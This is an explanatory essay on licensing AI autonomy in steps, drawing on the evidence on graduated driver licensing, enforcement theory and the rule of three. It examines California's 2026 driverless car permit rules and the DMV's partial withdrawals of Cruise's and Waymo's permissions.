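# Licensing AI autonomy in steps, and withdrawing it in part

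## What it means to license autonomy in steps

Graduated licensing means granting permission in steps. Each step allows more independence and requires more evidence that the holder will use it safely. Regulators apply versions of this system to pilots, medical devices and driverless cars. The best-known version is the licence that American states and several other countries give to new young drivers.

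An American teenager typically gets a full driving licence in three stages. For the first three to twelve months, the learner drives only with a supervising adult. The learner then drives alone under limits, usually on driving at night, carrying other teenagers, or both, before getting the full licence. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2016) report in *Association of Graduated Driver Licensing With Driver, Non-Driver, and Total Fatalities* that Florida started the first such system in the United States in 1996, and that every state had some form of it by January 2012. The reasoning, as Foss, Masten and Martell (2014) explain in *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, is that driving takes long practice to learn, so novices should get that practice where the risk of a crash is lowest.

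An authority that licenses in this way has six levers.

| Lever | What the authority does | Example from a young driver's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Gives a permission that the holder did not have | A learner may drive with an adult in the car |
| Condition | Attaches a limit or duty to the permission | The driver may go out alone, but not late at night |
| Widen | Lifts a condition or adds a new use | The night limit ends after a year |
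| Restrict | Takes back part of the permission and leaves the rest | The night limit returns after a run of offences |
| Suspend | Stops the whole permission until the holder meets set terms | The driver stays off the road for some months after failing an alcohol test |
| Revoke | Ends the permission | The driver must apply again from the start |

A condition and a restriction can have identical wording, but an authority attaches a condition when it grants a permission and imposes a restriction later, in response to something that happened. Imposing a restriction withdraws part of the permission. This is partial revocation. An operational restriction is a regulator's order that does this by narrowing a permit without suspending it, as California can with driverless cars. An authority that can't partially revoke a permission can only leave it alone or stop all of it.

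### What the young driver's licence achieves

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) is the broadest review of the evidence. It was written for Cochrane, a network that reviews health research. All 34 of its studies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, reported positive findings. The programmes and results varied too much to pool, so the review gives medians. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range of 8% to 27% across five studies. Injury crashes fell by a median of 21%. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of such reviews, lists only observational studies of graduated licensing and no randomised trials, so other changes in the same years could account for part of the fall.

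Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, also studied older teenagers. They counted the drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia for each quarter from 1986 to 2007. They compared quarters in which a state had a strong programme, with limits on both night driving and passengers, against quarters in which a state had no programme. Under strong programmes, the rate of drivers in fatal crashes was 26% lower at age 16 (rate ratio 0.74) but 12% higher at age 18 (rate ratio 1.12).

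For all four ages together, the ratio was 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. MDedge, a medical news service, reported the same team's estimates for strong and weak programmes combined as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds since 1996 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. By those figures, the increase among 18-year-olds offset about four-fifths of the reduction among 16-year-olds.

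Almost every American state exempts people who start driving at 18 from the staged licence. Harm might move to 18-year-olds because some teenagers wait until then and start with little practice and no limits. It might also move because teenagers who go through the stages reach 18 having driven less at night and with friends, and so meet those risks later.

Most later studies did not find the shift. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, in *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers*, pooled studies of single states and provinces and found no change at 18. They had only four studies for that age and called their findings exploratory.

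| Age | Fatal crashes under strong programmes: Masten and colleagues | Injury and fatal crashes under any programme: Zhu, Cummings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.84) | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.84) |
| 17 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.01) | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.96) |
| 18 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.23) | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) |
| 19 | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.13) | not estimated |

*Rate ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

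There is also little support for the idea that teenagers delay getting a licence to avoid the staged rules. Foss and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2011 paper, cite a national survey in which teenagers rarely named the staged licence as a reason for delay. They also followed about 1.65 million new drivers in California and North Carolina for up to three years from the first day each could drive alone. People who got their licence at 16 crashed less under the staged system than 16-year-olds had before it. For people who started at 17 or older, the change was negligible. Under the staged system, drivers who started at 18 were more likely than any other age group to have an injury crash in their first year, and the researchers could not explain why.

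A newer study from Ohio, *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), supports the same conclusion. Ohio requires anyone under 18 who wants a licence to take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours with a professional instructor, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for six months. These requirements end at 18. In their first year, drivers who started at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers, compared with 180 for those who started at 18. After adjustment for neighbourhood income and test performance, the younger group's rate was still 19% lower. People who wait until 18 may differ in ways the adjustment misses, and Ohio's package includes professional training as well as staged limits. Still, I would expect this pattern if the problem were the exemption rather than the steps.

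The remedy would then be to cover new learners of any age. Northern Ireland's new scheme has done so since 1 October 2026, as 4ni reported in *Kimmins Meets St Colman's Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026). Learners there must wait six months before the practical test, and new drivers under 24 face passenger limits between 11pm and 6am, according to 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026). Foss and colleagues were less sure that wider coverage would help, because the American rules had done so little for 17-year-olds.

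Harm could also shift to other road users if teenagers who may not drive at night walk or cycle instead. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues checked this using traffic deaths from 1995 to 2012. Among 16-year-olds, they found no significant rise in passenger, pedestrian or cyclist deaths, and total traffic deaths fell by 11%. Among 17-year-olds, total deaths did not change, but pedestrian and cyclist deaths may have risen (a ratio of 1.21, with an interval starting at 1.00).

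Moore and Morris (2024), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, studied an Australian rule that banned first-year drivers from carrying several friends late at night. Such trips had accounted for a fifth of those drivers' traffic deaths. Crashes of the targeted kind fell by more than half. Crashes also fell earlier in the evening, when the ban did not apply, and the improvement lasted beyond the first year, so the rule did more than keep novices off the road at bad hours. This is the best evidence here that a narrow, temporary limit can change how people drive afterwards.

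Limits do this even though many teenagers break them. In a California survey that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues cite, 44% of teenagers admitted to breaking the night limit and 31% admitted to breaking the passenger limit.

### Autonomy, capability and the licence holder

A driving licence sets how much a driver may do unsupervised, which is separate from how well they drive. A 16-year-old may be allowed to drive alone at 9pm but not at midnight, though their skill is the same at both hours. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools over several steps. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and divides autonomy into five levels. A weak agent that does a simple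 task unwatched can therefore have more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before every action.

They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can reach. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and low agency. The young driver's licence limits both. The supervising adult limits autonomy, while the night and passenger rules limit agency by restricting the situations in which the driver can act at all. A regulator can therefore hold autonomy down while capability rises, and a better test score is not in itself a reason to remove the supervisor.

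With a teenager, the skill, the decisions and the licence all belong to one person. With an AI system they come apart, and there are four candidates to hold the licence:

- The system itself, in a particular version. This fits the test evidence most closely, since testers examined that version. But software cannot pay a fine, and the next update may behave differently.
- The developer, who can repair faults and has money to lose. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" to developers.
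- The operator, the firm that runs the system from day to day. It decides where the system works and who watches it, and most licence conditions concern exactly those decisions.
- The user, who chooses the task and may be the only person placed to step in, but who often knows least about how the system fails.

Suspending a company's permit has wider effects than taking away one teenager's licence, because every vehicle or copy under the permit stops at once and customers who had no part in the failure lose the service. Since full withdrawal also harms these customers, a regulator has reason to hesitate before using it.

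### Why a smaller penalty can deter more

The case for partial sanctions starts from that hesitation. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992) made this case long before modern AI in *Responsive Regulation*, a book about how governments regulate business. They argued that a regulator whose only real power is to withdraw a licence often cannot use it. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that the public will accept it only for extraordinary offences. Firms know this, so the threat has little force. Juries similarly decline to convict when they think a mandatory sentence is excessive.

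Ayres and Braithwaite illustrated the gap with five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, and a law that provides only two penalties, suited to C and D. Offences A and B go unpunished because both penalties are too harsh. Offence E gets a penalty that everyone thinks is too light. Their solution is a ladder of responses, which they drew as a pyramid because the regulator uses the lower rungs most. The rungs, from lowest to highest, are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension and permanent revocation.

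The arithmetic is simple. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a full ban would cost a company 100, and that the regulator can bring itself to impose one after 5% of violations. A restriction, such as the loss of one type of road, would cost the company only 20, but the regulator imposes it after 50% of violations. The expected cost of a violation is the cost of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it:

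- Full ban: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- Restriction: 0.50 × 20 = 10

The restriction deters twice as much as the ban, although it is only a fifth as severe. For the ban to deter as much, the regulator would have to impose it after 10% of violations. This calculation assumes that the company cares only about its average loss. A company that a ban would bankrupt may fear a 5% chance of one much more than the average loss of 5 implies.

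Research on punishment gives this argument limited support. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* advises law enforcers to focus on making punishment certain, because some evidence suggests that deterrence fails when punishment is too unlikely. Braithwaite (2018) concedes there is generally little evidence that deterrence reduces crime. He still sees a role for it, partly because the threat of punishment can push people towards other measures that work better.

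One objection to mild penalties is that companies can treat them as a cost of doing business. If each violation earns the company 12 and costs it 10 on average, the company will keep violating. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin (1985) in which firms gain by delaying compliance and bargaining with the regulator, even where complying at once would be worth the cost. Their answer is to escalate, so that a second violation costs more than the first. If the regulator responds to the second violation with a wider restriction that costs the company 40, and inspects often enough to impose it half the time, the expected cost rises to 20 and the violation no longer pays.

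A restriction can also prevent crashes even if the company learns nothing from it. A company that has lost the right to operate on a type of road can't cause more crashes there while it obeys the order, whereas a company that is fined can pay and go on doing the dangerous thing.

A ban is easier to defend after a company has ignored a warning, a fine and a restriction than after a first offence, but escalation still depends on the regulator being willing to impose one. A company that doubts the regulator will ever go that far can treat the lesser penalties as a running expense.

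### How much a clean record proves

Widening a permission, by contrast, needs evidence of safety, most commonly a record without failures. Many young drivers' programmes use one. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found in its *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015) that where programmes made progress depend on a clean driving record, crash rates were 21% lower among 16-year-olds and 15% lower among 17-year-olds. Those programmes also had other features, and the agency could not isolate the effect of this one.

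A year without a crash is a weak test of an individual driver. In Ohio, 1,000 drivers who started at 16 had about 130 crashes in their first year, so at least 870 of them had none. That group must include most of the poor drivers as well as the good ones.

A standard result in statistics, the rule of three, shows how long a clean record has to be. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, where a trial might be a journey or a prescription. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is

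(1 − *p*)^*n*

As *p* rises, a clean record becomes less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a company needs about three million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials cannot rule out any rate up to it. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

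The rule assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand journeys along one street in dry weather are not independent, and copies of the same software share the same faults. In the extreme case where trials come in batches of ten and every trial in a batch must have the same result, 3,000 clean trials provide only as much information as 300, so the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

It also assumes that *p* stays constant, which means an unchanged system doing the same work. A clean record by day gives no bound on failures at night, so each time a permission is widened, the count for the newly permitted activity starts at zero. Likewise, if a developer updates the software after two million clean trials, the rule strictly applies only to later trials, and anyone who wants to count the earlier ones has to show by some other argument that the update did not make failures more likely.

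## California's permit ladder for driverless cars

California licenses driverless cars in three steps, each with its own permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test its vehicles with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and can take over. The company can then apply to test with that seat empty, and later to put the vehicles into regular use, which the DMV calls deployment.

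The current rules date from 28 April 2026. The DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that they allow driverless trucks, which the state had banned. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed to challenge the rules in court and that some state and federal policymakers have promised to undo them.

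California DMV's rules are in two documents titled *Order to Adopt*, one for Article 3.7, on testing, and one for Article 3.8, on deployment. Both apply to the top three levels of a driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 3 car drives itself, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the places, speeds, hours, weather and road types that its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car would need no driver anywhere.

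The manufacturer holds the permit, and "manufacturer" includes a company that installs its own driving system in another firm's car. In a robotaxi business, the same company usually operates the fleet. It also needs permission from another state agency to carry paying passengers.

### Going up

| Permit | Miles needed first: light vehicles | Miles needed first: heavy vehicles | How long it lasts |
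|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | None | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver | Until the DMV ends it or the company gives it up |

Heavy vehicles here are mostly goods trucks weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Their makers can complete up to 400,000 of each stage's test miles outside California. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles per stage. A Level 3 car always has a driver, so its maker can skip driverless testing and apply for deployment after 50,000 miles with a test driver.

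Public-road testing starts only after the first permit. To get that permit, the company must already have tested the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble its intended domain, and must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Test drivers need a clean recent record and training on the system. Only autonomous miles on public roads "throughout" the intended domain count towards the next permit, although for light vehicles the DMV sets no minimum for any one part of the domain, such as night driving or rain.

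Besides logging test miles, a company that applies for a deployment permit submits its collision reports and its records of hard braking and breakdowns in traffic. The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing has satisfied the DMV that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. As Inside Global Tech points out, the rules do not define that phrase, so the DMV has wide discretion.

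Once a company has a deployment permit, section 228.12 requires it to apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- operating at a different SAE level
- using a new type of road
- raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the approved figure
- operating in a new area
- removing a restricted condition, such as a kind of weather in which the car may not drive itself
- adding a new make or model of vehicle
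- changing the days or hours of operation

For a light vehicle, each such application requires at least 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. A heavy vehicle needs 250,000 miles. The company can complete the light-vehicle miles with or without a safety driver, but if it wants to widen a driverless *testing* permit, it must put the safety driver back for the 25,000 miles.

The list omits two important changes, so a company can replace its driving software or expand a deployed fleet from 50 cars to 1,000 without a new application. Developers update software often, and requiring fresh approval for each update would delay repairs as well as risky changes. The California DMV made this argument in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains how it revised the draft rules. It dropped a proposed eighth item partly because the item could have delayed updates that help firefighters and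 police switch the system off. The drawback is that a company can complete its required miles with one version of the software and deploy another.

### The safety case

The safety case is meant to cover what mileage doesn't show. The DMV defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk. The company must submit a description of its safety case at every step.

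The description has to address five areas. Functional safety deals with faults, such as a failed sensor. Safety of the intended function deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that mistakes a reflection for a clear road. The other three are the safety of the AI itself, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The DMV lists 14 kinds of information within these areas, including how the company tests for dangers it has not yet identified, how remote staff help a stuck car, and how long signals take to travel between the staff and the car.

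A company doesn't have to give the DMV all the evidence for its safety case, only a description of how that evidence supports the argument. The DMV explains in its Final Statement of Reasons that the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also dropped a proposal that companies report material changes to the safety case within ten business days, after companies objected that they couldn't tell which changes were material. It now sees the case when a company submits an application or when the DMV asks for it, and it may bring in outside experts to read it.

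This is still a firmer demand than the federal one. Inside Global Tech notes that for nearly a decade NHTSA has only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, and that most have submitted high-level descriptions of their products.

### Coming down

Section 228.22 allows the DMV to impose "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem does not call for full suspension or revocation. It names four operational restrictions:

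- fewer vehicles on the road each day
- a smaller domain, for example without a certain area, road type or kind of weather
- shorter hours
- a test driver or support worker back in the vehicle

The list is open-ended, and the DMV's announcement also mentions speed limits. Limits on fleet size, domain and hours reduce the public's exposure to the system without changing its autonomy, but putting a person back in the vehicle reduces that autonomy. Having to pay someone to sit in every car may cost a robotaxi company nearly as much as a suspension.

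The DMV therefore has the intermediate sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite argued a regulator needs, but it has not committed to an order for using them. The rules do not require a harsher penalty for a second violation than for the first, and neither article sets fines. A company cannot predict the penalty for a given failure, which weakens deterrence if the company expects leniency.

There are two routes to any of these sanctions, set out in sections 228.24 and 228.26.

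| | Ordinary action | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Unreasonable risk; misleading information; failure to answer an information request; lapsed insurance; any breach of the deployment rules | Imminent hazard; misrepresented safety information; autonomous functions that the company did not disclose; an open federal recall of the driving system |
| Warning | 30 days' written notice | None |
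| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| Date of the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| The order in the meantime | The DMV must postpone it if it has not decided in time | Stays in force |

An imminent hazard is an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" of causing severe injury before the DMV finishes investigating. If the DMV believes a fleet is unreasonably dangerous but cannot show an imminent hazard or another ground for acting immediately, the fleet can keep driving for at least 30 days, and longer if the hearing runs late.

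Immediate action shifts the burden to the company. It may lose a road type or its whole service for up to 21 days before a hearing, and that limit doesn't cover the wait for a decision. The DMV's director, or a DMV employee the director appoints, hears the case. This is quick, but it means the agency reviews its own order.

The general "unreasonable risk" ground for ordinary action against a deployment permit refers to the company's "testing" on public roads, probably because the DMV copied the phrase from the article on testing. A company could therefore argue that the ground does not cover a deployed fleet, though the DMV could often rely on a breach of another rule instead.

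Testing permits are easier to withdraw than deployment permits. The DMV gives 15 days' notice before an ordinary suspension or revocation. If testing poses an imminent hazard, the DMV must act at once, but it can choose whether to do so with a deployed fleet.

### Getting a permission back

To have a restriction lifted, a company sends the DMV data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift it. The rules set no minimum period, no number of test miles and no maximum failure rate.

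A company that has never had permission to use freeways must drive at least 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case to get it. A company that lost its permission after a failure must satisfy the DMV that it has fixed the problem, but the rules do not specify how much evidence that takes, even though its repaired software may be as untested on freeways as the first company's.

This is reasonable, because if every restriction carried a long retesting period, the DMV might hesitate to impose one, for the same reason that regulators hesitate to revoke. General mileage would also be a poor check on a specific repair. If a car had driven into a closed construction zone, another 25,000 miles of ordinary traffic might include only a handful of such zones. A better requirement would count encounters with the situation that caused the failure. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters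 without a repeat would put the failure rate below about 1% per encounter, and the company could stage many of them on a closed track. The DMV can ask for such evidence, but the rules don't require it to.

The rules on suspended and revoked permits are worded more loosely in places. Under section 227.52, a company whose testing permit the DMV has suspended must stop testing until it "has described" how it addressed the deficiencies. Read literally, this requires only a description. The deployment article is safer because it also requires the DMV to be satisfied before it lifts a sanction.

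### What the earlier rules allowed

California began with the lowest step, testing with a driver. Those rules took effect in September 2014, and 50 manufacturers had permits by February 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Rules for driverless testing and public use followed that April.

The 2018 deployment rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke a permit after 30 days' notice, or to suspend it immediately. The only narrower sanction was for recalls, when an immediate suspension applied just to the recalled vehicles. The DMV could still take away one permit and leave another, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. But it had no express power to remove freeways from a deployment permit while leaving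 the permit in place, the kind of limit that California put on Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026.

The older rule was stricter in two respects. It allowed immediate suspension whenever the DMV decided, from the vehicles' performance, that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The new rules replace that ground with imminent hazard, which is harder to prove. The older rule also kept a sanction in place until the DMV had verified that the company had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". Under the new rules, the DMV verifies that the company has described how it addressed the deficiencies, and must then be satisfied that it did address them. The difference may be small in practice, because the DMV can still say it is not satisfied if it doubts a repair. But the new wording is more helpful to a company that disputes a refusal to lift a sanction.

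### How the DMV learns of a problem

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The notice carries no fine under these rules, but it puts the violation on record and gives the DMV a reason to ask questions.

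The DMV can question companies in two ways. It can send a preliminary information notice to get facts about an incident, and a credible report from the public is enough to prompt one. It can also send a request for information to get a fuller account. With either, the DMV may ask for video, the software version, a list of all similar incidents and details of any repair. If a company fails to answer, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit for this alone. However, companies need only make a good-faith effort to reply within a "reasonable time", because the DMV removed fixed deadlines from its draft after manufacturers complained that they were too short. The DMV can demand a faster answer if it suspects an imminent hazard.

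Regular reports supply the rest:

| | During testing | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures in which a person took over | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Monthly | Not required |
| Collisions | On the federal timetable | On the federal timetable |

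Reports of system failures replace the older and broader "disengagement" reports. The mileage and collision figures let the DMV calculate a crash rate for each company. But at the step where a company usually starts to drive far more miles, it reports less often and stops reporting braking data. A quarterly report may describe a stuck car three months after the event. The DMV depends on collision reports, the police and the public to learn of a sudden fault in a deployed fleet.

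### What 50,000 miles can show

Suppose that a company completes its first 50,000 miles without a crash that injures anyone. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of injury crashes is

3 ÷ 50,000 = 0.00006 per mile, or 60 per million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, used an American average for human drivers of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. The bound is about 78 times as high. The comparison is rough, since one crash can injure several people and crashes per mile are more frequent on city streets than in the country as a whole. Even if the human rate in a city were five times the national one, the bound would be about 16 times as high as the city rate.

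| Miles without an injury crash | Where the figure comes from | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Widening a light-vehicle permit | 120 |
| 50,000 | One stage, light vehicles | 60 |
| 100,000 | Both stages, light vehicles | 30 |
| 500,000 | One stage, heavy vehicles | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | Both stages, heavy vehicles | 3 |
| 3.9 million | Miles needed to match the human average | 0.77 |

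The figures for both stages are generous because they are calculated as if the software stayed the same throughout and a safety driver made no difference. The figure for widening a permit can also be generous. If only 10,000 of the 25,000 miles are on the newly added type of road, the bound for that road is 300 per million.

Deaths are rarer, so the gap between the miles needed and the miles driven is wider. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The DMV reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that all companies with testing permits together drove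 a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. At that pace they would need about 30 years, and their combined miles would come from a mixture of different systems.

With bounds this loose, a dangerous system could pass. A system that injures people at ten times the human average, or 7.7 injuries per million miles, would cause an average of 0.385 injuries in 50,000 miles. If injuries occur independently, its chance of causing none is *e*^−0.385, or about 68%, and its chance of causing none over both stages is about 46%. A system can also pass without a clean record, because the company has to drive the miles and report what happened, and the DMV then judges whether the risk is unreasonable.

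A further problem in the first stage is that the safety driver prevents crashes, so a clean record reflects both the car and the driver. How often the driver had to take over because the system failed is more useful evidence, and 50,000 miles is enough to estimate that rate reasonably well. If it happened 50 times, the true rate is probably between one failure in 760 miles and one in 1,350. A company with that record should not remove the driver, and the DMV can tell this from the company's reports. The mileage requirement can therefore screen out systems that fail often. It also gives the company experience of local roads and lets the DMV see how the company handles incidents before it removes the driver.

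The mileage record cannot screen out a system that drives well for 100,000 miles and then kills someone. Evidence about that risk has to come from the safety case. It should show how the system behaved in large numbers of rare and dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a bus, and why results from simulations and test tracks should hold on the street. It should also explain why miles driven with older software still count, and what the car and the company's remote staff do when the system fails. A reviewer who sees only a description of this evidence can check whether the argument is coherent, but has to trust the company about the test results. The DMV can ask for those results, and it should for a first driverless deployment, because the mileage record provides almost no evidence about the risk of deaths.

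Most direct evidence on injuries comes after deployment. A fleet that drives a million miles a month would take about four months to reach 3.9 million miles, and during that time other road users would be exposed to any dangers the tests had missed.

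## Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026: two partial withdrawals

In August 2023, two companies were running driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since withdrawn part of each company's permission. Cruise lost the right to run cars without a safety driver anywhere in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company failed to mention the dragging. Waymo lost only its permission to drive on freeways, after its cars repeatedly entered lanes closed for construction.

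### Cruise's smaller fleet

In August 2023 California's passenger regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at all hours. A week later, on 17 August, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet during the investigation, running no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed.

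The DMV had to ask Cruise to shrink its fleet because its rules then did not expressly allow it to order a cut. But the threat of a suspension probably made Cruise more willing to agree.

The next serious incident came 45 days later, at about 9:30pm on 2 October. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), an unknown driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before its final stop.

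A human driver caused the first impact, and a careful person driving the second car might also have hit the pedestrian. The second movement was the car's error. Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the system had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to pull over after a side collision.

The fleet cap could not have done much about this. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of expected incidents but leaves each remaining car as dangerous as before. If the full fleet would have had an average of one serious collision in those 45 days, the chance of at least one would have been 1 − *e*^−1, or about 63%. With half the fleet, it would have been 1 − *e*^−0.5, or about 39%. The cap also did not address the fault that caused the dragging, and the fire engine collision had given the DMV no reason to suspect that fault.

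### What Cruise did not mention

The day after the collision, the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise staff to discuss it. According to the California DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended two of Cruise's three permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two for each permit.

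| Permit | DMV's action | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless deployment | Suspended at once | The cars' performance showed that they were not safe for public operation; Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| Driverless testing | Suspended at once | Public safety required immediate suspension; an act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk |
| Testing with a safety driver | Left in place | Not applicable |

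The collision happened under the deployment permit, so the DMV had to explain why it also counted against the driverless testing permit. In its order on the testing permit, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same way, and that running them was an unreasonable risk until it could determine otherwise. This inference is sensible for a fleet that shares its software, and it means that an incident under one permit can count against another.

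Both suspensions had no end date and would last until Cruise demonstrated that it had corrected the deficiencies. In the meantime, police could impound any car it ran without a valid permit.

Cruise at first disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, published a more critical account in January 2024. It found that Cruise staff had meant to play the whole video to regulators, but a poor internet connection had interfered, and staff who knew about the dragging did not then describe it aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive anyone.

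Intent matters for a criminal charge, but it made little practical difference to the DMV. Whether Cruise hid the dragging or merely failed to mention it, the DMV lacked the full footage for ten days after the meeting, and Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Two days after the suspensions, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that had left out the dragging. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It agreed to pay another $112,500 in a settlement with the state's passenger regulator.

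These sums total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never got its California driverless permits back, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the suspension was not the only cause.

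The DMV's action was legally a partial withdrawal, because Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it left Cruise with almost no commercial business, which was selling rides in cars without one. The DMV had earlier moved another company, Pony.ai, back to the same step after one of its driverless test cars hit barriers in the road. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV let Pony.ai drive again by late 2022 but required a safety driver, and then suspended it a second time. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of California.

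### Waymo's first trouble with closed freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area and Los Angeles in November 2025. According to its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had made operational changes.

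On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reproduced a passenger's post describing the car going through cones, swerving around trucks and speeding away from the police. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered several cities and came a day after Waymo had stopped all service in four others because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods.

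Waymo said its system entered construction zones sometimes because it failed to recognise them, and at other times because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better cone detection would fix only the first fault, since a car that detects the cones may still drive between them if its software ranks something else as more dangerous.

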